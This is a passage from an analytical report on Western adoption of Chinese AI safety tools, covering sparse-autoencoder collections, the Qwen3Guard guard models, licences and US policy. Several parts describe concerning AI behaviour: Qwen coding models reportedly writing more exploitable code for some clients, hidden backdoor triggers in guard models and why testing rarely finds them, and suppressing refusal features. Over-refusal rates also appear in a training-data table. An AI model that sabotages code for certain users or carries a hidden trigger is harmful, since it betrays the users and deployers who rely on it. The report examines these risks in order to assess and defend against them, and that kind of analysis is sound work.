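These papers often use Llama Scope to supplement work on another model. Luo and colleagues' main model is Gemma-2-9B, and they added Llama to see whether their findings held for a different design. The database-matching paper also calls Llama its second model family. An obvious reason is that Google's collection came first and covers more models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, with SAEs for three sizes of Gemma 2, in August 2024, two months before Llama Scope. Researchers can use Gemma Scope alone to test whether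 an effect grows with model size, but Llama Scope covers only one size.

| Collection | Developer | Base models | Layers covered | SAEs for chat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | All for 2B and 9B, some for 27B | Some, for 9B |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3, up to 27B | All | Yes, for all sizes |
| Goodfire's SAEs | Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | Layer 19 for 8B | Yes, for both |
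| Llama Scope | Fudan University | Llama 3.1 8B | All | None |
| Qwen-Scope | Alibaba | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | All | Only for Qwen3.5-27B |

Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a collection that focuses more on chat models, in which every SAE for a base model has a counterpart adapted to the instruction-tuned version. It also includes tools that span several layers. Neither Chinese collection offers this, so a researcher who wants to study chat behaviour and doesn't need a particular model has good reason to choose Google's.

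The closest Western substitute for Llama Scope is Goodfire's SAE for the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. It covers only one layer, but it may suit chat text better because Goodfire trained it on the instruction-tuned version and built on earlier work with a million real chatbot conversations. Neuronpedia also hosts Llama 3.1 8B SAEs from EleutherAI, an American research group.

A search found no published test comparing Llama Scope with Goodfire's or EleutherAI's SAEs on the same Llama activations. Studies that use both Llama Scope and Gemma Scope don't show which is better, because the base models differ. In Luo and colleagues' study, for example, the SAE method did well on Llama and badly on the smallest Gemma, which has about a quarter as many parameters. A researcher could make a cleaner comparison by running Goodfire's SAE and Llama Scope's layer-19 SAE on the same texts, in both the base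 and the instruction-tuned model, and measuring how much of the activations each reconstructs with the same number of active features.

### What Alibaba did with Qwen-Scope

Qwen-Scope is the larger of the two Chinese collections. It covers seven base models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters, and each of its 14 sets has one SAE per layer. Going by the models' layer counts, that makes 544 SAEs, more than twice as many as in Llama Scope. Each SAE has between 32,000 and 128,000 features, with 50 or 100 active at a time. Alibaba Cloud says the team trained them on half a billion tokens sampled from the models' pretraining data.

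*Qwen-Scope* proposes four uses for the SAEs: steering a model's output, analysing benchmarks, sorting or creating training data, and improving training. Each steering example is a single case. In one, the team suppressed stray Chinese. In another, they activated a feature for classical Chinese, and the model continued a modern story in a literary style.

If the questions in a benchmark mostly activate the same features, many of them are probably redundant. Across 17 benchmarks, the team's feature-based measure of redundancy had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with a direct measure based on the scores of 26 model checkpoints. Using the feature-based measure could save developers from running every question on every version of a model.

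The team also used features to measure the overlap between two benchmarks. MATH, a set of competition problems, activated 63% of the features that GSM8K, a set of school problems, activated. The team concludes that developers who use MATH can safely drop GSM8K. That conclusion seems too strong, since more than a third of GSM8K's features were not activated by MATH.

To detect toxic text, the team found features that respond to toxic examples much more often than to clean ones, then flagged any text that activated one of them. The method reached an F1 above 90 in English, and it kept about 99% of its performance when the team used only a tenth of the labelled examples to find the features. Features found in English worked less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic.

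This doesn't make Qwen-Scope a substitute for a guard model, because half the test texts were toxic and the team reports no comparison with Qwen3Guard or any other guard.

**Creating safety data.** The Qwen team looked for safety-related features that its existing training examples never activated. It had a language model write prompts to match the descriptions of those features, and kept only the prompts that activated them. The resulting data covered 99.74% of the target features. The team then trained Qwen3-8B on different mixtures (results in per cent):

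| Safety examples used in training | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts refused | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 existing | 22.0 | 34.5 | 71.75 |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 ordinary synthetic | 20.0 | 36.0 | 72.00 |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 feature-based | 24.0 | 20.5 | 77.75 |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0 | 21.5 | 78.75 |

The 8,000 feature-based examples did nearly as well as 120,000 existing ones. But the whole gain over the other small mixtures came from the model refusing fewer harmless prompts. Attacks succeeded slightly more often, so "safety accuracy" is a misleading name for what improved.

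To stop models from slipping into Chinese, the team penalised them during training for activating Chinese-language features on text in other languages. In one setting, the share of responses with stray Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22% for Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 0.96% to 0.66% for Qwen3-8B.

Another experiment trained models not to get stuck repeating themselves. This fault is rare during ordinary reinforcement learning, so a model has few examples to learn from. The team used a repetition feature to produce one repetitive response in each group, and the model learned from its low reward. Repetition fell much faster than with ordinary training in all three models tested. The effects on other abilities were mixed. Compared with ordinary training, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on a multilingual mathematics test and lost 1.5 on a test of following instructions. An earlier attempt to use features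 to produce better responses had failed, partly because steering can make text less fluent.

### Early outside use of Qwen-Scope

The first confirmed Western use is a medical study, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, by researchers at Macquarie University and the public health service in Sydney, and at the Politecnico di Bari in Italy. They investigated why models judge the urgency of a medical case differently when they must pick a letter from A to D instead of answering freely. They gave 60 cases to Qwen3-8B and two Gemma 3 models, keeping the clinical text identical in both formats.

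Using the SAEs, the researchers found that each model's medical features responded to the description of the patient in both formats, but were inactive at the point where the model chose a letter. The researchers could also identify emergencies almost perfectly from the features' activity on the description, whichever format followed. The difference between formats therefore seems to arise when the model turns its assessment into an answer, although the researchers can't rule out differences they didn't measure.

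The evidence is weaker for Qwen than for Gemma. Qwen scored 6.7 points lower when answering freely, but with 60 cases this could easily be chance. The researchers analysed one Qwen layer, chosen from four by reconstruction error, and even there the SAE failed to reconstruct about a third of the activity. One reason may be a mismatch between the SAE and the model. The paper describes its three models as instruction-tuned, while Alibaba trained the Qwen-Scope SAEs for Qwen3-8B on the base version.

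Another Alibaba team has trained SAEs directly on instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, the team used them to steer the models towards refusing requests and promised to publish the SAEs within months. These SAEs wouldn't have solved the Sydney team's problem, because the first release for Qwen3-8B stops at layer 8 and the medical study used layer 31.

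Some outside researchers make their own SAEs for Qwen models. Neuronpedia's home page lists sets by Adam Karvonen and by Chanin, who co-wrote SAELens. Chanin's SAEs for Qwen3.5 appear above Qwen-Scope in a list that seems to run from newest to oldest, so Chanin probably published them after Alibaba's were available. The site also lists two small Qwen3.5 models that Qwen-Scope doesn't cover, so Chanin may have been filling that gap, and the later release needn't reflect distrust of Qwen-Scope or problems with its quality.

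Neuronpedia's home page lists 40 models, of which 12 are Qwen and 18 are Google's Gemma. Chinese models are evidently a normal subject of study there, so Qwen-Scope has a potential audience.

### Interest in the method is changing

Researchers have also become more doubtful about SAEs in general. Kantamneni and colleagues found in 2025 that SAEs did not consistently improve concept detection. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC San Francisco questioned features that other researchers had linked to reasoning.

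Researchers usually look for reasoning features by comparing text that contains step-by-step reasoning with text that doesn't. But reasoning text also contains words such as "wait" and "therefore", and a feature may respond only to those. Ma and colleagues inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into text without reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the supposed reasoning features across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then used a language model to help write text without reasoning that activated the remaining features they examined, and paraphrases of real reasoning that didn't, so no feature passed all their tests.

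This is a warning for anyone planning to use Llama Scope R1, because its base model is a reasoning model and its users are likely to look for this kind of feature. The same warning applies to Google's SAEs.

At least one large Western laboratory has also given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. Google DeepMind said so when it released Gemma Scope 2.

Researchers also have newer methods to choose from. Neuronpedia hosts one from Anthropic, the natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. The medical study used this method alongside SAEs, but only on Gemma 3 12B, the only model for which its researchers could get an open version.

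The site's featured releases also suggest that its focus has shifted. As of October 2026, its home page most prominently featured newer methods from Anthropic, while Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope appeared further down in the general list. But one of the nine featured releases was a newer Fudan tool for tracing how a model reaches its output, so the site's staff evidently still promote Chinese work when it uses a method of current interest.

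If fewer Western papers use Llama Scope over time, the decline is best compared with that of the original Gemma Scope, which is about the same age. A similar decline in both would suggest that researchers had switched to other methods or newer base models. A much steeper decline for Llama Scope could reflect falling interest in Llama itself as plausibly as distrust of Fudan.

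## Do licences and software requirements help or hinder adoption?

Licensing is a point in Qwen3Guard's favour. Alibaba released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets a company run it, change it and sell products containing it, while Meta and Google attach their own conditions to their guards. The terms for ShieldLM, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope are harder to establish because the licence labels on their download pages don't include everything a company needs to know. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard is harder to adopt because it needs custom code and particular versions of other software.

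### What the licences allow

Qwen3Guard's licence, Apache 2.0, does not limit the number of users or list forbidden uses. A company that redistributes the model must include the licence text, keep the existing notices and mark any files it has changed. It can keep a modified version private or sell it under different terms. Alibaba trained the guard from its own model, so no other company's terms apply.

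Alibaba lists prohibited uses of Qwen on a corporate page, *Model Governance*. Those rules aren't part of the Apache 2.0 licence, so breaking them probably wouldn't end a company's right to use the guard.

The licence allowed Istanbul's water utility, İSKİ, to compress the 4B Stream model and republish it under the same terms, according to İSKİ's *Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B-bnb-fp4*. (Turkey is outside this report's definition of Western.) Compression cut the memory needed for the model's weights from 8.05 to 2.67 gigabytes, so the guard can share a graphics processor with a chatbot. On 200 test examples, the compressed version had an F1 of 84.3, compared with 83.3 for the original, a difference İSKİ attributes to noise.

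The MIT licence, which thu-coai lists for the 14B version of ShieldLM, is just as permissive and requires little more than keeping the copyright notice.

Qwen-Scope's download page lists a custom licence called "qwen". This is probably Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement* (2024), though the page may link to a different version. That agreement lets companies use, modify and redistribute the material for free, including in products, but a company needs a separate licence if its product has more than 100 million monthly users. A company that distributes a model trained using the material must display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen". Chinese law governs the agreement, and disputes must go to the courts in Hangzhou, where Alibaba is based. Few companies have 100 million users, so the Hangzhou clause is more likely to concern a Western company's lawyers.

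### How a base model's terms reach other tools

A developer who retrains someone else's model can't waive the original owner's rights. ShieldLM's 14B version is a retrained copy of Alibaba's Qwen-14B-Chat, so the MIT label can't remove Alibaba's conditions. Zhang and colleagues accordingly ask non-research users to follow the base model's licence. The download page names the base model but doesn't mention its licence.

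That licence is probably Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement* (2023), under which using any part of the material counts as accepting the terms. The other three versions of ShieldLM are based on other companies' models, so a company would have to check the terms for the version it wants.

American base models have licence conditions too. Under Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024), anyone who distributes a product containing Llama must include a copy of the agreement, display "Built with Llama" and follow Meta's use policy. If they use Llama to train another model and distribute it, its name must start with "Llama". Taiwanese researchers trained TWGuard from Llama Guard 3, so they would have to rename it before releasing it. They could have kept the name if they had started from Qwen3Guard.

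The naming rule applies even to a developer who uses Llama only to write training data, according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*.

Users of Nvidia's Nemotron guard must follow both Nvidia's licence and Meta's, because Nvidia trained it from Llama 3.1. Nvidia also used Alibaba's Qwen3-235B to label some of the training data as safe or unsafe. Alibaba released that model under Apache 2.0, so Nvidia doesn't have to add a "Built with Qwen" notice. A Western company that picks Nvidia's guard to avoid Chinese software still gets one trained partly on a Chinese model's safety labels.

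Llama Scope's case is less clear because an SAE contains none of Llama's weights. He et al. mark it Apache 2.0 and don't mention Meta's licence. But they trained it on Llama's internal activity, which may count as "outputs or results" under Meta's agreement. If so, the naming rule applies, and the name "Llama Scope" already satisfies it.

Goodfire, the American company with an SAE for the same Llama model, is more cautious and makes users agree to Meta's licence on the download page for *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-SAE-l19*. The difference matters little in practice, because applying either SAE to Llama requires Llama itself. A company selling an interpretability product that includes both Llama and Llama Scope has to follow Meta's terms, whatever licence is listed for Llama Scope.

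Goodfire also removed features it considered toxic before releasing its SAE, and safety researchers who want them must request them from the company. Llama Scope's page mentions no such removal, so Llama Scope may be easier to use for studying how Llama represents harmful content.

### Qwen-Scope's caution

Qwen-Scope's download pages carry a warning headed "Caution", worded identically for a Qwen3 model and a Qwen3.5 model. It prohibits using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities". "Non-scientific research purposes" probably means "purposes other than scientific research". The warning also forbids using the tools to create and spread harmful information that violates "public order, good morals, and socialist core values". Violators automatically lose their authorisation, and the project's owner has the final say on what the warning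 means.

The first prohibition shouldn't be a problem for university researchers, such as the Sydney team that studied medical triage. For a company, much depends on what counts as interfering. For example, a bank might run a Qwen model and use an SAE to alert staff when a feature linked to fraud becomes active. The bank is only observing the model, so the caution shouldn't apply.

The bank might suppress the model's refusal feature to test whether its guard model catches the resulting harmful text. This is useful safety testing, but it interferes with the model, and a bank's private testing may not count as scientific research.

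Read literally, the caution would also prohibit companies from using Qwen-Scope to improve their models, which Alibaba Cloud encourages them to do. It is more likely aimed at people who want to remove a model's safeguards.

An article on the technology site AI-Radar, *Qwen-Scope*, interprets the caution similarly and describes it as part of the licence. But the 2024 agreement has no such clause and doesn't mention interpretability or socialist values. It lets Alibaba Cloud end a user's rights for breaching "this Agreement", not for ignoring a notice on a download page. If Qwen-Scope uses that agreement, a company could argue that the caution isn't binding, while Alibaba could argue that anyone who downloads the files accepts it. A company that plans to change a model's behaviour with Qwen-Scope would be wise to get Alibaba's written permission.

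Western companies have similar rules. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) prohibits intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures, with no exception for research. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* bans attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters". Both policies are part of the models' licences, so they are more clearly binding than Qwen's caution.

Llama 3.1's older policy does not ban circumventing safeguards, so Llama Scope is a safer choice for work on refusals. Researchers may not worry much about these clauses, though. The team at the University of Technology Sydney weakened refusals in both Gemma and Llama and published the results, even though Google's wording could cover the Gemma experiments.

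### How the Western guards compare

The table compares the main conditions for guard models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard is there because it is about as accurate as Qwen3Guard.

| Guard model | Licence | Main conditions for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | Apache 2.0 | Keep notices and mark changes |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | Apache 2.0 | Keep notices and mark changes |
| ShieldLM 14B | MIT, plus the base model's licence | Follow Alibaba's terms for the base model |
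| WildGuard | Apache 2.0, plus an access form | Agree to use it for research |
| Nemotron guard | Nvidia's licence and Llama 3.1's | Display "Built with Llama" and follow Meta's use policy |
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1's | The same, and share contact details |
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 4's | The same, and give a legal name and date of birth |
| ShieldGemma | Gemma's | Accept Google's terms and pass on its use restrictions |

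Qwen3Guard's licence is more permissive than those of the guards from Meta, Google and Nvidia, but no more permissive than that of OpenAI's guard. A company that can't accept Meta's terms could therefore still choose an American guard.

The biggest difference is in the European Union. Meta's Llama 4 policy gives people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Meta describes Llama Guard 4 as "natively multimodal", so an EU company apparently can't run it. The company could still buy a product containing Llama Guard 4 from an American supplier, because the restriction doesn't apply to end users.

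This may have narrowed the choice for OVHcloud in France and Gcore in Luxembourg, which both offer Qwen3Guard, but neither company gives it as a reason for offering the model. Both could still have offered Llama Guard 3, which handles only text.

Meta also requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence. It counts users only in the month before each Llama version came out, so a company that passes the limit later isn't affected. Alibaba's 2024 agreement has a lower limit and no cut-off date, so Qwen-Scope's terms may be less permissive than Llama's for a very large company.

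WildGuard's terms are confusing. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released it under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. But to download it through the *Model Card for WildGuard*, people must describe their intended use and agree to use it "for research purposes". Researchers can easily accept that, but a company that wants to filter customer messages would need to ask Ai2 whether that is allowed.

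Google approves access to ShieldGemma as soon as a user accepts its licence. But in the *Gemma Terms of Use*, Google reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise". It is unclear how Google could restrict a copy on a customer's own server, but the wording alone could put off a company that needs its filter to keep working.

### Why Stream needs special software

A model's files are mostly numbers, which a standard program on the user's machine uses to do the calculations. Stream's two classifier heads don't fit the standard design, so Qwen supplies its own Python code. To load the model, a developer must set the trust_remote_code option to true. The software then downloads the code from Qwen's page and runs it with the same access to files and networks as the developer's own programs.

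A security team has good reason to object to this, whichever country the code comes from. Malicious code could copy customer data or passwords. The publisher, or someone who has broken into the publisher's account, could also change the code after a review. The file history on Qwen's page shows that Qwen updated the main code file after first uploading it. There is no sign that the code does anything harmful.

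The risk is manageable. The two Python files total about 40 kilobytes, so an engineer could read them in a day. The company could then keep its own copy of the reviewed version and run it on a machine with no internet access. But many companies would find it simpler to choose a guard that doesn't need this extra work.

Stream's code also works only with certain versions of Transformers, the library most developers use to load open models. Qwen recommends version 4.55 or later, but Mozilla.ai warns in its guide, *Qwen3Guard-Stream*, that the code fails on version 5. A company whose other models need version 5 would have to run the guard in a separate software environment.

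Faster programs for serving models to many users offer little support for Stream. SGLang, one of the most popular, can run it only in a special version, which its developers hadn't merged into the main program when İSKİ wrote its guide. Qwen promised vLLM support, but İSKİ reports that the vLLM request was closed as "not planned". İSKİ therefore advises vLLM users to choose Gen.

Gen avoids these problems because it is an ordinary language model that outputs its verdict as text. It needs no custom code and runs in the standard versions of vLLM and SGLang. Developers who check only finished responses don't need Stream's token-by-token mode and can use Gen instead. İSKİ found that Stream gave the same labels when it processed each finished response in one pass, which took 78 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 6,224 seconds token by token.

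Download pages showed 11,613 downloads in one month for the 4B version of Gen and 512 for the 4B version of Stream, possibly in a different month. Alibaba made both models, so distrust of the company can't easily explain a gap of more than 20 to one. Stream's software requirements probably explain part of the gap, but Gen also suits more tasks, such as labelling datasets.

Several versions of ShieldLM also ship custom code, and ShieldLM has no equivalent of Gen to use instead. Western guards can also be awkward to set up. Meta's Llama Guard 4 required a preview version of Transformers at release, but that version came from the library's own developers, so users didn't have to run Python files from the model's page.

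### Whether licences have influenced anyone's choice

Searches found no company or researcher who cites licensing as a reason for choosing or rejecting Qwen3Guard, ShieldLM, Llama Scope or Qwen-Scope. Some users do check the terms. One complained on Hugging Face, in *license_link points to a missing LICENSE file (404)*, that the licence link for a Qwen coding model pointed to a missing file, although the page listed the model as Apache 2.0.

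The best evidence that licences matter to developers is Google's decision in 2026 to replace its custom licence with Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4, its newest open model. Google had acknowledged developers' frustration with AI licensing, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Announces Gemma 4 Open AI Models, Switches To Apache 2.0 License*. In its announcement, *Gemma 4* (2026), Google praised Apache's "well-understood terms". It presumably expected the change to attract users. Qwen3Guard has had the same advantage, an Apache 2.0 licence, since its release.

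A permissive licence can't help adoption at companies that rule out Chinese models altogether. Willison (2025), in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, quotes Nathan Lambert as saying that people "vastly underestimate" how many companies do this.

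## Does Chinese origin keep Western users away?

Chinese origin probably keeps some Western users away from these tools, but there is no direct evidence of how many. Searches found no survey, purchasing rule or public statement in which a Western organisation rejected Qwen3Guard, ShieldLM, Llama Scope or Qwen-Scope because it was Chinese. Lambert's remark that many companies rule out Chinese models was about general models and included no numbers. The French host OVHcloud comes closest to commenting on a guard's origin. It warns about Chinese ideas of toxic content but still recommends Qwen3Guard.

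### The case for caution

Users can complain when a guard model blocks a harmless message, but often nobody finds out when it passes a harmful one, because catching such messages was the guard's job. A developer who wanted certain texts to get through could train a guard to label them "safe", and the guard would still score well on ordinary benchmarks. No evidence of such a flaw has come to light in any of the Chinese tools, but the worry is that users would have trouble finding one.

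The Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party make a broader version of this argument in a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, published on 20 November (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They argue that a company that installs a model also takes on the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it, and that these people increasingly "answer to Beijing". They warn that the models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

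The chairmen mainly compare Chinese AI models with equipment from Huawei, a Chinese network supplier. A House committee warned about Huawei's equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove, because anyone can modify a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

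The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that widespread use of Chinese AI spreads the Communist Party's ideology and security weaknesses "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger" (CNAS, 2026). For Qwen3Guard, an inherited flaw is more plausible than a planted one. The model learned many of its labels from other Qwen models, so it could have picked up their blind spots without anyone at Alibaba intending it.

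Outsiders also can't inspect what went into the base model. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* rates Alibaba's disclosures about Qwen3, the base model for Qwen3Guard. The first 16 indicators cover training data, and Alibaba met three of them by disclosing the total amount of data, the sources of the synthetic data and the purpose of that synthetic data.

A former US diplomat complains in Just Security that Chinese developers, unlike American ones, don't test their models rigorously or document them extensively. This criticism doesn't fully apply to Qwen3Guard, whose developers published scores for both modes on more than a dozen test sets. But those scores measure ordinary accuracy, so they wouldn't help find a flaw that affects only rare texts.

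### What the law forbids, and what is only proposed

The main American rule in force is the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* (text in AGORA). It requires the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer or High Flyer's affiliates, and forbids contractors to use such AI in their work for the Pentagon. The ban doesn't name Alibaba, Tsinghua or Fudan.

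For other Chinese developers, the law only requires the Secretary of Defense to consider issuing guidance against AI the Secretary judges a national security risk. If that guidance covered Alibaba, contractors couldn't use Qwen3Guard on Pentagon work without a waiver. Whether the Secretary has issued any such guidance is unconfirmed.

Several summaries make the ban sound wider than it is. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes it as covering systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The law firm Freshfields likewise counts AI from every company domiciled in those countries as banned. Its *AI Supply Chain and Security* also says contractors and their suppliers should expect to certify compliance and could face a fraud claim if they get it wrong. A cautious contractor relying on one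 of these summaries might drop Qwen3Guard even though the mandatory ban doesn't cover it.

The mandatory ban probably affects one of the Fudan group's releases. Llama Scope R1 works only with a version of Llama that DeepSeek retrained, so a contractor would need a waiver to use the two together on Pentagon work. The law allows waivers for scientific research. The original Llama Scope needs only Meta's model.

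Private companies outside defence work are free to use Chinese models. A CNBC report from July 2026, quoted by Slashdot, says that some government departments have banned these models but that US companies may use them. A search found no European rule that restricts AI tools by country of origin, and two EU-based companies, OVHcloud and Gcore, openly offer Qwen3Guard.

Smalley reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) that the House chairmen's 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Separately, a bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

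| Measure | Status | Effect on Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon ban on DeepSeek and High Flyer | In force | None |
| Pentagon guidance on other Chinese AI | Allowed by law, use unconfirmed | A ban on Pentagon work, if the guidance covers Alibaba |
| Ban on Chinese models in federal contract work | Recommended by the House chairmen | A ban on federal work |
| Bill on American open models | Before Congress in September 2026 | Publicity about risks |

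### What governments have tested

The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of its standards agency, NIST. In 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. CAISI later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was "highly censored in Chinese", to about the same degree as DeepSeek's R1-0528.

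CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026, according to NIST's website. It also assessed Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). All three are general models. We found no government evaluation of a Chinese guard model or SAE, so a company can't cite an official verdict for or against Qwen3Guard.

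The country of origin is also a rough guide to how a model behaves. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, asked Chinese and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. Ozerov (2026) reports in *How pro-China are Chinese models?* that the results varied more than the common perception suggests. When asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and listed the kinds of organisation that have documented violations.

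### Measurements of other Qwen models

In October 2026, Hirundo and Interpretic AI each published measurements suggesting that some Qwen models behave differently on matters that concern Beijing. Both companies also publish modified versions of Qwen meant to fix this problem, so they have an interest in finding one. anoni.net, which describes both studies in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), had found no independent replication by 1 November.

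Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder-30B, a coding model, repeatedly write the same web service, which let users register, log in and store private text. The instructions differed only in the sentence that named the client. Hirundo then ran standard attacks on the finished apps and called an app exploitable if at least one worked.

| Measure | Client of concern | Comparison client |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable apps | US defence contractor: 70% | Chinese defence contractor: 59% |
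| Exploitable apps when the prompt also asked for security | US defence contractor: 74% | Neutral client: 59% |
| Apps that let any logged-in user read everyone's private data | Hong Kong pro-democracy group: nearly half | Neutral client: about a third |

According to Hirundo's statistical tests, each of the three gaps is unlikely to be due to chance. But Hirundo tested only one model on one task, which had shown the clearest gap in a small sample of 11, so the gap on a typical task is probably smaller. Hirundo says it can't tell whether anyone introduced the gap on purpose. The three gaps were no longer significant in its modified model, though a different comparison, between the US contractor and the neutral client, still showed a significant gap.

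An earlier American test supports the same conclusion. In May 2026 the defence contractor Booz Allen ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese coding models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. The prompts made the user appear to work for a US defence contractor, a Chinese organisation or a Russian defence contractor, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Three of the four Chinese models wrote significantly more vulnerable code for a US government user, according to a summary of Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026). One of the three, Qwen3-Coder, produced about 130% more vulnerabilities.

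Booz Allen's test used different tasks and measures from Hirundo's, so it isn't a replication, and Booz Allen isn't a neutral party because it sells to the US government. Still, two separate tests of Qwen3-Coder are harder to dismiss than one.

Interpretic AI measured political censorship in a newer general model, Qwen3.8-27B, using 145 Chinese-language questions from a study in *PNAS Nexus*. A second language model judged the answers. On the 113 sensitive questions, it rated 98 of the original model's answers (86.7%) as censored, compared with 4 (3.5%) from Interpretic's modified version. Interpretic doesn't name the judge model or say whether anyone checked its ratings by hand, and it has published no code for the modification.

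Neither result applies directly to Qwen3Guard. The guard doesn't write code, and its Gen version receives the same instructions every time, with no sentence about the client. The guard also comes from an older generation of Qwen than the model Interpretic tested, and Alibaba retrained it to label text rather than answer questions.

A test by the research project SpeechMap is more directly relevant because it covered the Qwen3 generation, from which Alibaba built the guard. anoni.net reports that in May 2025 SpeechMap found these models broadly censored on topics critical of China. The censorship was most thorough in Chinese, also present in English and less consistent in Finnish. The false alarms in the Taiwanese study fit this pattern, since they involved Chinese-language prompts. Because the censorship varied by language, a clean result in Finnish wouldn't show much about English.

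Hirundo's method would carry over to Qwen3Guard better than its numbers would. A tester could take a few hundred harmful prompts that Qwen3Guard catches, insert the name of a different country or organisation into each, and see whether the guard starts to miss some of them. A test for political limits checks for false alarms instead.

### How far testing can go

Anyone who runs Qwen3Guard on their own machines sends no text to Alibaba. Even the House committees accept that running Chinese models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

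A locally run guard can also do less damage than a coding model. Gen's output is a few words, which the company's software reads and acts on. At worst it blocks harmless text or passes harmful text, and the chatbot behind it may still refuse a harmful request. A flaw in code written by Qwen3-Coder, by contrast, ends up in a product, where attackers can exploit it for years. (Stream's custom code is a separate risk, which a company can manage by reviewing the files.)

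Local use doesn't rule out a hidden trigger, a word or phrase that makes the guard pass whatever comes with it. Testing can't either. Suppose the trigger appears by chance in one text out of a million. A test with 100,000 texts would have only about a 10% chance of including it:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000} \approx 0.095$$

Even if the test included the trigger, the tester would probably not recognise it. Qwen3Guard already misses many harmful texts in ordinary tests, so one more miss would look like another mistake. A deliberately chosen trigger would probably be much rarer than one in a million, because its designer wouldn't want users to stumble on it.

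Targeted tests like the one with swapped names do better, but they find only the triggers a tester thinks of. A company might weaken a trigger by retraining the guard on its own examples, but it couldn't confirm that the trigger was gone.

A second guard from an unconnected developer is more useful, because a trigger in one guard is unlikely to work on the other. But if the company blocks whatever either guard flags, it gets the false alarms of both, so two guards that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless messages could together block up to 10% of them. The company could instead run the second guard only on a sample of the messages that the first one passed, which takes less compute. This would expose a weakness that shows up often but would probably miss a rare trigger.

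These limits also apply to guards from Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia. Somebody at an American company could plant a trigger too, and a customer's tests would be no better at finding it. The case against Qwen3Guard therefore depends on believing that Alibaba has more reason to plant a flaw than OpenAI does, or would find it harder to refuse if its government asked. A defence contractor could reasonably worry about that, but it's hard to see why anyone would target a shop whose chatbot answers questions about deliveries.

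SAEs raise much less of this concern. Llama Scope makes no decisions about users, and researchers can check it against Llama by measuring how well it reconstructs the model's activity and what happens when they change a feature. A faulty SAE would lead to errors in a research paper. The concern is greater for a company that uses an SAE to trigger alerts in a live system, because it relies on the SAE's output much as it would on a guard model's.

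### American companies that use Chinese models

Some well-known American companies use Chinese models for important work. Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen to run an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The food delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's models. These examples come from the House report, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

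So Chinese origin doesn't always rule out a model, even one that writes to customers. A company that trusts Qwen to do that would have little reason to reject Qwen3Guard for its origin alone.

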